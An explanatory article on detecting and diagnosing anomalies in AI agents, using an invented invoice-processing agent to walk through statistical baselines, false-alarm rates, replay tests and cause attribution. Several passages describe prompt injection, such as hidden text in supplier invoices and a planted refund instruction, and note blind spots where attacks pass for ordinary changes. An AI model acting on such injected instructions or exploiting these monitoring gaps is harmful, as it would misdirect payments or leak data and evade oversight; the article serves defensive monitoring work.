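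### Whole distributions and sequences of tools

The median cost can stay the same while the costs of individual runs change, for example if simple invoices become cheaper to process and complicated ones more expensive. A two-sample test can detect this by comparing all of today's runs with all the reference runs. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates the share of runs in each sample that cost no more than a given amount, and finds the amount at which the two shares differ most. With 8,000 reference runs and 400 from today, a gap of about seven percentage points or more would arise by chance one time in twenty. That calculation assumes the runs are independent, so similarities between invoices from the same day would cause extra false alarms.

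*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) proposes such a test for each agent in a mobile network, with an alarm only if the difference lasts. It does not specify the test, threshold or window, which it says "require a deployment study".

The company can compare each tool's share of the calls in a run with its share in a typical run. In a typical run, each of the six steps accounts for one sixth of the calls. A run with four part-deliveries to fetch has nine calls, of which four ninths go to delivery records and one ninth to each other step. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares gives a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (no tools in common), which here is 0.28. The distance would also be 0.28 if timeouts led to four requests for the same order, so the investigator has to check which tool's share rose.

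A distance is never exactly zero in practice, and it can be large even when nothing has changed. *AgentMark* (2026) measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another such distance, between the distributions of an agent's behaviour in repeated runs of the same tasks. It was about 0.07 to 0.08 for the first step. Over whole runs, it was 0.18 on a set of tool-use tasks and 0.46 on a set of simulated household tasks, because small early differences led to different later steps.

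To find the distance to expect by chance, the operator can draw many random samples from the reference runs, each the same size as the sample to be checked, and compute their distances. The sizes have to match because small samples differ more by chance. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a simulation with 100 runs per agent in which a poorly calibrated threshold was 0.126 instead of 0.052, and one agent whose behaviour had been deliberately altered got only a mild warning.

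Shares don't reflect the order of calls. To include it, the company can count how often each tool follows each other tool in the reference runs, turn the counts into probabilities, and score each step of a new run by −log₂ of its probability. If the agent fetches the delivery record after the order 90% of the time, that step scores 0.15. If it has looked up a supplier 8,000 times and never sent an email next, the raw probability of that step is zero and its score would be infinite. The usual fix is to add one to every count. With ten possible next steps, the probability becomes 1/8,010 and the score about 13. It is best to keep the highest score in each run as well as the average, since one strange step in a long run barely changes the average.

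This works only if the order of tool calls is fairly stable. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times each on several models and found an average consistency of 0.87 for that order, but only 0.69 for the arguments. An unfamiliar argument is therefore weaker evidence than an unfamiliar order.

Some tasks also have several valid orders. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes an agent that guides a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort to two hospital departments, in either order. It handles this variation by learning short units that stay stable wherever they occur in the run. Longer patterns need far more data, because ten tools can form 100 pairs but 1,000 sequences of three. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) sorts every call into one of four types, roughly acting, planning, checking and exploring, which leaves only 64 sequences of three. But emailing a supplier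 and releasing a payment would then both count as acting.

### Detectable changes and important ones

With enough data, almost any change is detectable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that reliably detecting a two-point improvement in an agent's benchmark score takes about 9 runs of each version, while a one-point improvement takes 36, because halving the effect quadruples the runs needed. A CUSUM would detect the invoice agent's lasting rise of 0.75 standard deviations, which is a real change, but the rise comes to about half a cent per run, or $2 a day, too little to justify an investigation on cost alone.

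The opposite mistake is to act on a change that is large enough to matter when the data cannot show that it is real. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* ran the same agent, unchanged, on the same 18 questions, and three of the runs cost $20.58, $23.67 and $26.91. The highest was 31% above the lowest. Yet the automatic process for improving the agent would by default accept any modification that cut the cost by 5% in a single run.

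It makes sense to require both a high score and a minimum size of change, with the minimum set separately for each signal. For cost, the company might ignore anything under 20%. Tuesday's median passes both tests because it is 9.4 scale units and 58% above normal, which comes to roughly $28 a day. For emails to unfamiliar outside addresses, the minimum should be a single email, because an average increase of half a cent per run might come from a two-cent email in every fourth run.

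Operators can also build the minimum into a CUSUM chart by choosing a larger k. SigmaXL, another maker of statistics software, passes on advice from the statisticians Woodall and Faltin to use a value such as 0.9, with h = 4.65. The chart then reacts slowly to changes of up to one standard deviation and quickly to those of 1.5 or more.

### Many checks, many false alarms

A company that checks five signals daily for each of its 50 agents makes 250 checks a day. At three sigma, 250 × 0.0027 gives about 0.7 false alarms a day, or around 20 a month, if the signals are normally distributed and independent. Checking hourly would raise that to about 16 a day.

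Long tails increase the number of false alarms. If the daily values had the spread that Smékal found for single runs and the company didn't take logarithms, about 1% of them would exceed the upper limit, causing roughly two and a half false alarms a day. Signals from the same agent, such as cost and tool calls, also tend to move together, so false alarms arrive in clusters that can look like confirmation. Extra rules for spotting patterns on a chart add more false alarms. In a SigmaXL simulation, applying eight common rules at once produced one every 88.5 checks instead of every 370.

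The simplest remedy is a stricter limit. Limits of about 3.7 standard deviations would reduce false alarms from the 250 daily checks to one every 20 days, and Tuesday's 9.4 would still far exceed them. Another option, which Microsoft's product offers, is to alert only after several violations within a set period, though this delays the alert. How many alerts are real also depends on how rare real problems are, which matters most for attacks.

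AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* is looser, recommending warnings at two sigma and critical alerts at three. Under the same assumptions, a two-sigma limit would give the company about 11 false warnings a day. That may be tolerable on a dashboard that someone glances at each morning, but not if someone has to investigate each warning. Does and colleagues note that too many false alarms can lead people to ignore the signals altogether.

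AWS also suggests starting limits for particular faults:

- five times the session average for tokens spent in a reasoning loop
- three times the normal rate of tool calls
- a doubling of stored memory within an hour
- twice the historical average cost for a workflow with several agents

These limits are for behaviour that is clearly out of control. On the invoice agent's bad Tuesday, tool calls were 1.5 times normal and cost was about 1.6 times normal, so neither would have reached its limit.

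### Are two to four weeks enough?

AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting any thresholds, saying that too little history produces false positives and erodes confidence in the system. It gives no measurements to support that period, and other vendors' requirements differ. Microsoft's thresholds need at least three weeks of data to learn a weekly pattern, and Datadog, a monitoring company, requires three full cycles of any pattern its software is to learn. CloudWatch, which AWS recommends for the job, trains on at most two weeks of data, so its model would not use a third or fourth week.

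Research on control charts suggests that a few weeks of daily values are too few to set reliable three-sigma limits. Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, simulated charts with limits estimated from different amounts of data and recommended at least 300 values when each point is a single measurement. With fewer, some charts gave false alarms very early and others ran for a very long time without one. Does and colleagues report that later work, which accounted for differences between the reference samples that users happen to draw, often found that charts of variability need thousands of values.

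The invoice agent would need about 14 months to produce 300 daily medians, and its model and prompt would probably have changed by then. With 20 values, an estimated scale that is a quarter too low would not be unusual. The intended three-sigma limits would then sit at 2.25 true standard deviations, and the company would get a false alarm every 41 checks instead of every 370.

Whether four weeks are enough therefore depends on what the company wants to estimate. The 8,000 runs in the window are plenty for estimating the shape of the cost distribution or the usual order of tools, though they all come from the same 20 days. Daily limits have to be estimated from only those 20 days. For a sample this small, Does and colleagues recommend widening the limits so that the false-alarm rate stays acceptable with, say, 90% probability, although detection then takes somewhat longer.

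Statistical adjustment cannot make up for events missing from the baseline window, and a four-week window includes at most one month-end. AWS's *Operationalizing CloudWatch Anomaly Detection* acknowledges that its detector cannot model a one-off event such as Black Friday. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* calls for a reference period that includes peaks and seasonal variation. Covering annual peaks would take at least a year of data. Until that much data exists, the finance department has to tell the people who monitor the agent when the year-end invoices are due.

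## Why can one anomaly fit several causes?

The invoice agent's score of 9.4 shows that Tuesday was abnormal, but not why. What the operator observes depends on four things, and each can change without the others:

observed behaviour = f(work, tools and data, model, attacker)

The factors that determine an invoice-processing agent's behaviour include the invoices that arrive, the databases it uses, the software that connects it to them, and an attacker's influence, which is usually zero. A baseline describes only the behaviour. When the behaviour changes by more than chance would explain, something that determines it must have changed too, but the operator can't work out what from the behaviour alone.

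Statisticians call this an identification problem. If two explanations predict the same observations, collecting more of them cannot show which explanation is right. A run of nine tool calls could contain four requests for delivery records or four requests for the same order. If the company logs only the number of calls, a million runs are no more help than 400. The company needs a different kind of evidence, such as the names of the tools.

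The same problem affects predictive models whose correct answers (labels) arrive late or never. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), more unlabelled data let analysts measure a change in a model's inputs more precisely, but analysts still can't identify which mechanism produced it without assuming some link between the old data and the new. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of change, because each method relies on an assumption about what changed.

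### A fall in activity or a failed join?

The most detailed study of what happens when that assumption is wrong, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), also concerns a predictive model, which predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will fail to renew. One input is how much each customer has been listening. That figure can fall because customers are listening less, or because of a failed join, where the database could not match customers to their listening records and the software filled in zeros. Customers who have lost interest are more likely to leave, but a failed join has no effect on whether customers renew.

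In an invented example with 1,000 customers, the model predicts that every customer recorded as inactive will leave. In the reference period, 200 customers are inactive. Half of them leave, as do a tenth of the active customers. Some months later, 600 customers are recorded as inactive.

| | Reference period | Customers really listen less | Join fails for half the customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as inactive | 200 | 600 | 600 |
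| Of these, later leave | 100 | 300 | 140 |
| Recorded as active | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, later leave | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Model's F1 score | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the customers who leave and wrongly flags few others. The score rises if customers have changed and falls sharply if the join has failed. But at the time, the company can see only how many customers are recorded as active and inactive, and those numbers are the same in both cases.

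Two common methods estimate the score before the outcomes are known. One, importance weighting, uses the old customers, whose outcomes are known, and counts some more and others less so that the old data resemble the new. Here each inactive customer would count three times and each active customer half. This method assumes that inactive customers leave as often as they used to, and its estimate is 0.64 whichever explanation is true.

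Optimal transport instead pairs each new record with an old one so that the total difference between paired records is as small as possible, then gives each new record its partner's outcome. It assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not. It would pair the 600 inactive records with the 200 old inactive customers and 400 of the old active ones, predict that 140 of the 600 will leave, and give 0.36 either way.

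Leest and colleagues tested both methods on real subscriber data. They simulated a real change by resampling the data to include more customers with low activity, and a failed join by setting activity to zero for a random half of the records. They also combined the two. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 random draws, both for the two methods and for assuming that the score had not changed.

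| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held. When its assumption failed or the changes were mixed, it did worse than assuming no change at all. With mixed changes, this may be because the two effects on the score partly cancelled out.

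### What is it worth to know the cause?

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each change separately. If the pipeline's records show that a join failed for 30% of customers, the engineer breaks the same join for 30% of the old customers, whose outcomes are known. The engineer then weights the old customers to match today's mix, using only inputs that the fault did not affect, and runs the model on the result.

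The combined method was tested on twelve benchmark datasets and on three further cases, which predicted subscription renewals for a streaming service, trip durations and loan defaults. The tests added three kinds of fault: missing values, out-of-date values and changed calculations. The combined method had the lowest average error in 27 of the 30 combinations of data, fault and performance measure. For the streaming service with missing values, its average error in estimating the F1 score was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting, 0.16 for optimal transport and 0.11 for assuming no change. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score.

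The experiments also estimated how much repairing a given fault would improve the model. Allowing for the change in customers made these estimates more accurate in every combination. In a simulated twelve-week case with five faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, the join that supplied customer profiles was failing for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed table of payment types mattered more. In week 12, refreshing the out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score.

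The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop appeared even in the data without added faults, and the share of customers who left nearly doubled at the same time. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause.

All the added faults were simulated, and the main experiments assumed that someone had already identified each one correctly. A further test with four simultaneous faults left some of them unidentified, and the estimates improved as more were identified. No test included a misidentified fault. The results are good evidence that knowing the cause improves the estimates, but they don't show how often an operator would find it. They also cover only two of the four causes, since nobody attacked the system and the model stayed the same.

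### Detectors with a built-in answer

Some monitoring methods lead their users to assume one cause for an alarm that could have several. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared detectors that track a model's mistakes with one that tracks only its inputs. People usually respond to an alarm from the first kind by retraining the model, because they assume the relationship between inputs and correct answers has changed. In tests on artificial data, these detectors also raised alarms when only the mix of inputs had changed. Retraining then used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy by 0.002. The input detector missed every change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers.

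Oda's monitor uses both inputs and correct answers, and it classified every change in the artificial data correctly. It would probably still misclassify a failed join. In the example of the 1,000 customers, the share of "inactive" customers who leave falls from 50% to 23% when the join fails. That looks like a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, so the monitor would recommend retraining the model on the broken data. The monitor also has a sensible third category, "incomparable", for cases where the old and new data barely overlap. For example, if all the invoice agent's work suddenly came from a new kind of supplier, no old invoices would be similar enough to show whether the agent's behaviour had changed.

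Attacks and faults can also look alike in AI agents. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort traces from groups of cooperating agents into normal runs, several kinds of attack, and faults such as hallucination, where a model makes something up. It recognised 95% of the normal runs but tended to label attacks as hallucinations. In both cases, an agent drifts from its task while its text still reads plausibly. The classifiers ran on GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, two small, older models. Newer models may do better, but they would still need some difference in the trace to tell the two causes apart.

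Legitimate changes can look just as suspicious. When Solomon and colleagues gave a team of travel-planning agents a new weather tool, their anomaly detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 89%. Rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%.

People who run predictive models describe the same problem. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. In five of the groups, participants found it easy to detect a change in the data but hard to tell a technical fault from a harmless shift. One said of the metrics, "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down." That participant's team had once spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change several steps upstream. The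 researchers did not check the participants' accounts against incident records.

### Weighing the causes of Tuesday's anomaly

Evidence that fits several causes can still make some more likely than others. The company can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each cause is. It starts with a prior for each cause, which is the cause's probability before considering the evidence. It multiplies each prior by the probability that the cause would produce the evidence, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

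The numbers in this example are invented. The first sign is that the cost and number of calls were higher on Tuesday. The second is that the agent read a data source that is not in its baseline.

| Cause | Prior | Chance of higher cost and more calls | Probability after the first sign | Chance of a new data source | Probability after both signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed business conditions | 50% | 0.2 | 40% | 0.1 | 62% |
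| Error | 30% | 0.3 | 36% | 0.01 | 6% |
| Model drift | 19% | 0.3 | 23% | 0.02 | 7% |
| Attack | 1% | 0.5 | 2% | 0.8 | 25% |

For the attack, the first step is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is about 2% of the four products' total of 0.252. An attack is more likely than any other cause to raise cost and calls, but it ranks last because attacks are so rare.

Both attacks and many ordinary events can produce unusual names and high volumes of activity in system logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models searching logs for attacks flagged a lot of harmless activity, and their explanations suggested that they were reacting to these signs.

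The new data source raises the probability of an attack from 2% to 25%, because 0.005 times 0.8 is 0.004, a quarter of the new total of 0.016. A business change is still the most likely cause, since a new warehouse with its own system would explain both signs. But the company should now investigate a possible attack, because the decision depends on the possible loss as well as the probability. If an investigation costs $1,000 and would prevent a $20,000 loss in the event of an attack, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 5%.

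The result is only as reliable as its inputs, and the prior for attacks is especially hard to estimate because most companies have seen few attacks. If that prior were 0.1% instead of 1%, with the difference added to the prior for business changes, the final probability of an attack would be about 3% and the investigation would no longer be worth its cost.

The calculation also assumes the two signs are independent for any given cause. They probably aren't, because reading an extra source usually takes an extra call, which costs money. If 30% of the business changes that raise costs also bring in a new source, rather than 10%, the probability of an attack falls from 25% to 11%, which is still high enough to justify investigating.

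More than one cause can also be at work. An attacker can strike in the same week that a new warehouse opens, so proof that the warehouse caused the anomaly rules out an attack only if we assume a single cause.

The 0.8 can also mislead. If the agent had read no new source, the same calculation would cut the probability of an attack from 2% to 0.4%. That would be falsely reassuring if the attacker wanted only data that the agent already reads every day, such as suppliers' bank details.

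Both signs require a baseline because they are comparisons. Nine calls and $0.19 would be low for many agents, and they count as "higher" only because this agent normally uses six calls and $0.12. The company can recognise a source as "new" only if it has a list of the sources the agent used before.

### When causes coincide or trigger one another

On November 18, 2025, much of the web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, began to fail. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions had caused a query to return duplicate rows. These doubled the size of a file of inputs for the machine-learning model that judges whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The file then exceeded a limit and crashed the software that routes traffic.

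Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack for two reasons. The query ran every five minutes and at first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Then Cloudflare's public status page went down, although it runs entirely outside the company's infrastructure. Because the two had failed together, some of the team concluded that someone might be attacking both, but the status page failure was a coincidence.

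After the fault was repaired, a backlog of people trying to log in, together with repeated attempts, overloaded Cloudflare's customer dashboard for most of an hour. Someone who looked only at the dashboard's traffic in that hour would have correctly identified a surge in demand from real customers, but the earlier error had caused that surge.

Similar chains occur in agent systems. In an example from *Agent System Operations* (2026), a change to one agent's data format makes a second agent's tool call fail, and then a third agent's check fails. All three agents look abnormal, but only the first needs repair.

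For the invoice agent, a legitimate business change could lead to an error. The move to part-deliveries quadruples the requests for delivery records, which slows the delivery database, and the agent starts to repeat requests that time out. Business conditions and an error then both contribute to the extra calls. If the company attributed all the extra calls to part-deliveries and updated the baseline, it would accept the timeouts as normal.

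A routine change can also make an existing fault much worse. In August 2025, a bug was sending some requests for one of Anthropic's models to the wrong servers, at first about 0.8% of them. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers, and in the worst hour on August 31 the share reached 16%. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but because the change was routine, the company did not immediately connect the two. An investigator who relied on the date alone would have blamed the change and missed the bug, which was more than three weeks older.

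Causes can also hide one another. During the Claude Code problems in spring 2026, the lower reasoning default saved tokens for almost two weeks while the caching bug was using up users' limits. Later in April, Anthropic released a model that wrote more than its predecessor, together with an instruction to keep answers short. When two changes push token use in opposite directions, the total can stay within its usual range even though the model and the software around it both behave differently.

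## How can an anomaly be traced to its cause?

To trace an anomaly to its cause, an investigator needs evidence from outside the baseline and can start with what is easiest to collect. The first checks are whether the measurement is sound, whether the anomaly began around the time of a deployment or business event, and which agents, users or tasks it affects. Replaying stored inputs and reading the unusual traces take more work. If the agent may be leaking data or misdirecting payments, containing it still comes before finding the cause.

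### Measurement, timing and scope

A dashboard can show an anomaly while the agent behaves as usual, for example after a field in the trace is renamed. To check, the company compares the dashboard with an independent record. If the dashboard shows nine tool calls per invoice but the databases logged no more queries than on Monday, the recording is probably wrong. If the queries rose too, the change is real, though all four causes remain possible. The comparison can mislead when both figures share a source. For example, the provider's token counts feed both the trace and the bill, so a counting error would appear in both.

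Measures of success need the same check. Hu, Shukla and Huang point out in *Verifying the Verifiers* that a coding agent may fail a benchmark task because the task is ambiguous, the test gives inconsistent results or the environment is broken.

Next, the company compares the time the anomaly started with its log of changes. A sudden start just after a deployment suggests an error, or model drift if the deployment introduced a new model. A start on the day a purchasing policy took effect suggests a business change. If nothing in the log matches, an attack or an unannounced change by the provider becomes more likely, but only if the log is complete.

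Anomalies often coincide with logged changes that did not cause them. If a company logs changes on 40% of days, an anomaly with an unrelated cause will fall on one of those days 40% of the time. Finding a logged change on the same day as an anomaly therefore multiplies the odds that a logged change caused it by at most 2.5.

An anomaly can be correctly matched to a recent change even when the underlying fault is in another component. In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each token of Claude's output and removed an old workaround that no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips, and without it some requests began to produce wrong results. The problem began after the rewrite, and rolling the rewrite back helped, but the underlying fault was in the compiler.

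Dates are most useful for shortening the list of changes to examine. After the Claude Code problems in spring 2026, Anthropic had its models review the code changes that had caused them. Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when it could also see the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

The third check is which work the anomaly affects. The four stories about the invoice agent's bad Tuesday differ here:

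- Hidden text from the supplier portal would affect only invoices that came through the portal.
- Timeouts in the order database would affect every kind of invoice, and any other agent that uses the database.
- A new model would affect all the agents that run on it, including those that never handle invoices.
- Part-deliveries would affect only orders with several deliveries, however the invoice arrived.

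This check can mislead when a fault at the provider reaches only some users. During the August 2025 routing bug, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and some were affected far more than others. A customer might reasonably have looked for something unusual about the affected users, when the fault was in Anthropic's routing.

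### Replay tests

A replay test runs stored inputs through the current system and compares the results with those stored earlier. Suppose the company replays 200 of last month's invoices. If they again take six calls and cost $0.12 each, the agent handles old work as it did before, so the cause is more likely to be a change in the new invoices or a fault in the live tools. If they now take nine calls each, the anomaly occurs even without the new invoices, and model drift or an error becomes more likely.

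The result of a replay depends on where the agent's tool responses come from. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mock replay, in which the agent receives the recorded responses, from live replay, in which the tools run again. Today's database timeouts cannot affect a mock replay, so an anomaly that appears only in live replay suggests a tool fault. But the live databases have also changed since last month. The invoice agent would find every old invoice already paid and would behave differently for that reason alone. Live replay also needs a test copy of the payment system, or the agent might pay suppliers twice.

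Recorded answers cause problems when the agent makes calls that are not in the record. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. Developers can then run some of these live with new code and take the rest from the record. The replay returns each tool's recorded answers in order and stops with an error if the number of calls differs. A model that opened every invoice twice would trigger that error. The company would learn that the agent's behaviour had changed, but not what a full run now costs.

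Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small incidents, including one in which an agent mistook a sum of money for a number of shares. In all six, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one. However, they simulated the model's responses and wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. The experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would catch.

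*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) instead matches recorded answers to the parameters of each call, so a second request for the same invoice can get the same answer. This still fails if the agent makes a request it has never made before, because the recorded answers no longer apply once it takes a new path.

Random variation also makes causes harder to trace. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that hosted models can give different answers to identical requests even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the arithmetic depends on how many requests the server processes together. Tool output can vary too. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of 111 coding-agent runs and reproduced 80 exactly. The other 31 printed values that change from run to run. A company comparing two versions of a system should therefore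 use many runs and send both versions the same inputs. *FIRE* (2026), which tests new versions of large online services, sends recorded requests to both versions and randomises which starts first, so an unusually heavy request affects both.

Replays can also match one another yet differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a simulated system at 24 points and restored five copies from each. A fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the actions, and the simulated tools failed at random. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would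 fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final result was the same in every condition, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. For the invoice agent, a replay of Tuesday's invoices in Tuesday's conditions should first reproduce the $0.19.

The state of the databases also matters, because earlier runs may have changed them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a clean copy of the code, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

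A normal result from a replay weakens the case for an error only if the replay recreates the conditions that trigger the error. The Claude Code caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a replay without that pause would not have reproduced it. The effects of the compiler fault even depended on whether debugging tools were switched on.

### Dividing an anomaly between inputs and model

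Replays can also show how much each of two simultaneous changes contributed. Suppose new kinds of invoice arrived on the same Tuesday that the provider changed the model. The company replays old and new invoices through both models, with the tools working normally, and gets these median costs:

| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $0.12 | $0.16 |
| New model | $0.13 | $0.19 |

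The total rise is $0.07. The new inputs alone add $0.04 and the new model alone adds $0.01. The other $0.02 appears only when both change, perhaps because the new model reads each document twice and the new invoices come with more documents.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it, averages over the possible orders of change:

- If the inputs change first, they add $0.04 and the model then adds $0.03.
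- If the model changes first, it adds $0.01 and the inputs then add $0.06.

The inputs' share is ($0.04 + $0.06) / 2 = $0.05, and the model's is ($0.03 + $0.01) / 2 = $0.02. The shares add up to $0.07 because the method splits the joint effect equally.

That equal split is a convention, and a decision may require a different number. Going back to the old model would save the company $0.03 per run ($0.19 minus $0.16), more than the model's $0.02 share, because the new invoices would still arrive.

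An attack and a business change both arrive as new inputs. Invoices with hidden instructions and invoices for part-deliveries could produce the same four costs, so the experiment cannot separate them. The investigator has to look at where the invoices came from and what they contain. They can check whether the purchasing department agreed to part-deliveries, whether the warehouse received them, and whether the file contains text that a person would not see.

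If there is hidden text, one more replay can help. The company deletes the text, leaves everything else the same and runs the invoice again several times. If the extra supplier lookups and the email disappear, the text caused them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend testing any claim about why an agent acted as it did in this way, by restoring the same state and changing only the part of the history thought to be the cause. Anthropic similarly removed lines from its instructions to Claude Code to measure the effect of each, and found that the instruction to keep answers short was harming performance.

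The swap experiment can't be completed if the provider has retired the old model, because nobody can then measure the $0.16. The company would still have the old $0.12 in its records and could measure the $0.13 and $0.19, but it could calculate the split only for the order in which the model changes first. In that order, $0.01 of the increase is attributed to the model and $0.06 to the inputs.

Tools also complicate the experiment, because the new model may request data that nobody recorded, and live tools may now return different answers. Adding tools as a third factor means testing eight combinations instead of four. Even without those extra tests, the company can tell that another factor raised the cost if the new inputs and new model together cost only $0.15 in replay but $0.19 on the day. Timeouts in the live database are one possible cause.

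Small experiments are also unreliable. If repeated runs vary by the factor of 1.34 that Smékal found, 20 runs of each combination give the model's $0.02 share a standard error of just over $0.01, so the true share could easily be zero. With 400 runs of each combination, the standard error falls to about $0.003, and the experiment costs roughly $240.

### Attribution for predictive models

Shapley values can also divide a fall in a predictive model's performance among changes in its data, as Zhang, Singh and colleagues showed in *Why did the Model Fail?* (2023). The model stays fixed, and each process that generates the data gets a share of the fall. In a hospital, one process might determine patients' ages and another how test results depend on age. The method estimates how well the model would perform under every combination of changed and unchanged processes. The hospital can't observe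 what would happen if only its patients' ages changed, so the method reweights the old records, much as importance weighting did for the streaming customers.

Tracing an anomaly to its cause by reweighting old data requires strong assumptions. The analyst must know which variables influence which and must have recorded all of them. The processes that generate the data must change independently of one another. Whatever occurs in the new data must also have occurred in the old, because reweighting cannot account for a kind of patient who never appeared before.

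Zhang and colleagues use a simple case to show why the analyst needs to know the direction of influence. A model predicts Y from X, and both have risen. Either the rise in X caused the rise in Y, or the reverse. The model's error can grow by the same amount in both cases, so the fall in performance does not show which rise caused the other.

On three datasets where Zhang and colleagues knew what had changed, the method gave the correct attributions and simpler methods did not. In a more realistic test, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to four in the South. They left out some of the older Midwestern patients to create a known difference in age. The Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. Retraining with more older patients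 reduced the rise by 36.6%. That worked better than retraining on the two regions combined or on a sample of 250 Southern patients.

The method was also tested on tissue images from five hospitals, where it attributed most of the fall in accuracy to differences in the images and less to differences in how images relate to the presence of a tumour. This agrees with earlier research, but nobody knows the true shares. None of these tests included a change in the model itself or an attack.

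### Causal system maps

Someone has to work out which variables influence which before using a method like this. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing a map of cause and effect that covers both the software and the outside world. An investigator uses it to answer three questions in turn:

1. Which subsystem is responsible, and which team runs it?
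2. Which component of that subsystem could have introduced the change?
3. If the cause is not internal, could a change in the outside world explain it?

At each stage, the investigator checks whether a quantity changed more than its direct causes can explain. For instance, the number of delivery records the invoice agent fetches should depend on the number of deliveries in the order. If orders now have four deliveries and the agent fetches four records, the change came from the orders. If orders still have one delivery but the agent makes four requests, something has changed in the agent or its tools.

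Leest and colleagues use the example of a company that sends offers to customers who might leave. When the ranking of the offers shifts, the team asks the first question and traces the change to the data on customers' activity. It then asks the second and might find that the software failed to read some of the activity logs, which would end the search. If the team finds no internal fault, it asks whether something outside, such as poor service, made customers less active.

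If no known outside factor explains the change, the result is "Cannot Determine". The cause could still be an internal fault or an outside factor that nobody put on the map. This result keeps the team from assuming that an unexplained change must be natural. However, the maps have no category for attacks, so manipulated inputs could appear as an outside change or remain undetermined.

Leest and colleagues propose the maps but did not evaluate them, and they list controlled experiments and case studies as future work. They also acknowledge that the approach needs extensive logging, including a way to follow individual records through the whole system, which remains an open problem.

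### Reading the unusual traces

The last step is to compare unusual runs with ordinary runs on similar work and find where they first differ. This comparison is often the best way to recognise an attack, because the trace can show the hidden instruction and what the agent did after reading it.

The step that does the damage may not explain why it happened. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a message containing an instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund the money, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call results from the decision before it.

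Shah's method finds such decisions by returning to each step, letting the model choose again many times and counting how often the run still ends badly. Each new choice changes everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. The method found the right step in a small artificial system with a known cause, but Shah tested it only with simulated tools.

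Incomplete logs limit what anyone can learn from a trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the 184 failed runs in Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for finding faults in multi-agent systems. Its logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs, and in at least 21% of cases this was too little to identify the fault reliably. Privacy rules can also limit tracing. In 2025, they prevented Anthropic's engineers from freely reading conversations that would have helped them reproduce bugs.

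Language models can help people read large numbers of traces. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a method called AgentRx, in which a model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy. These rules are in effect a declared baseline for a single run. AgentRx checks every step against them and passes the results to another model to judge.

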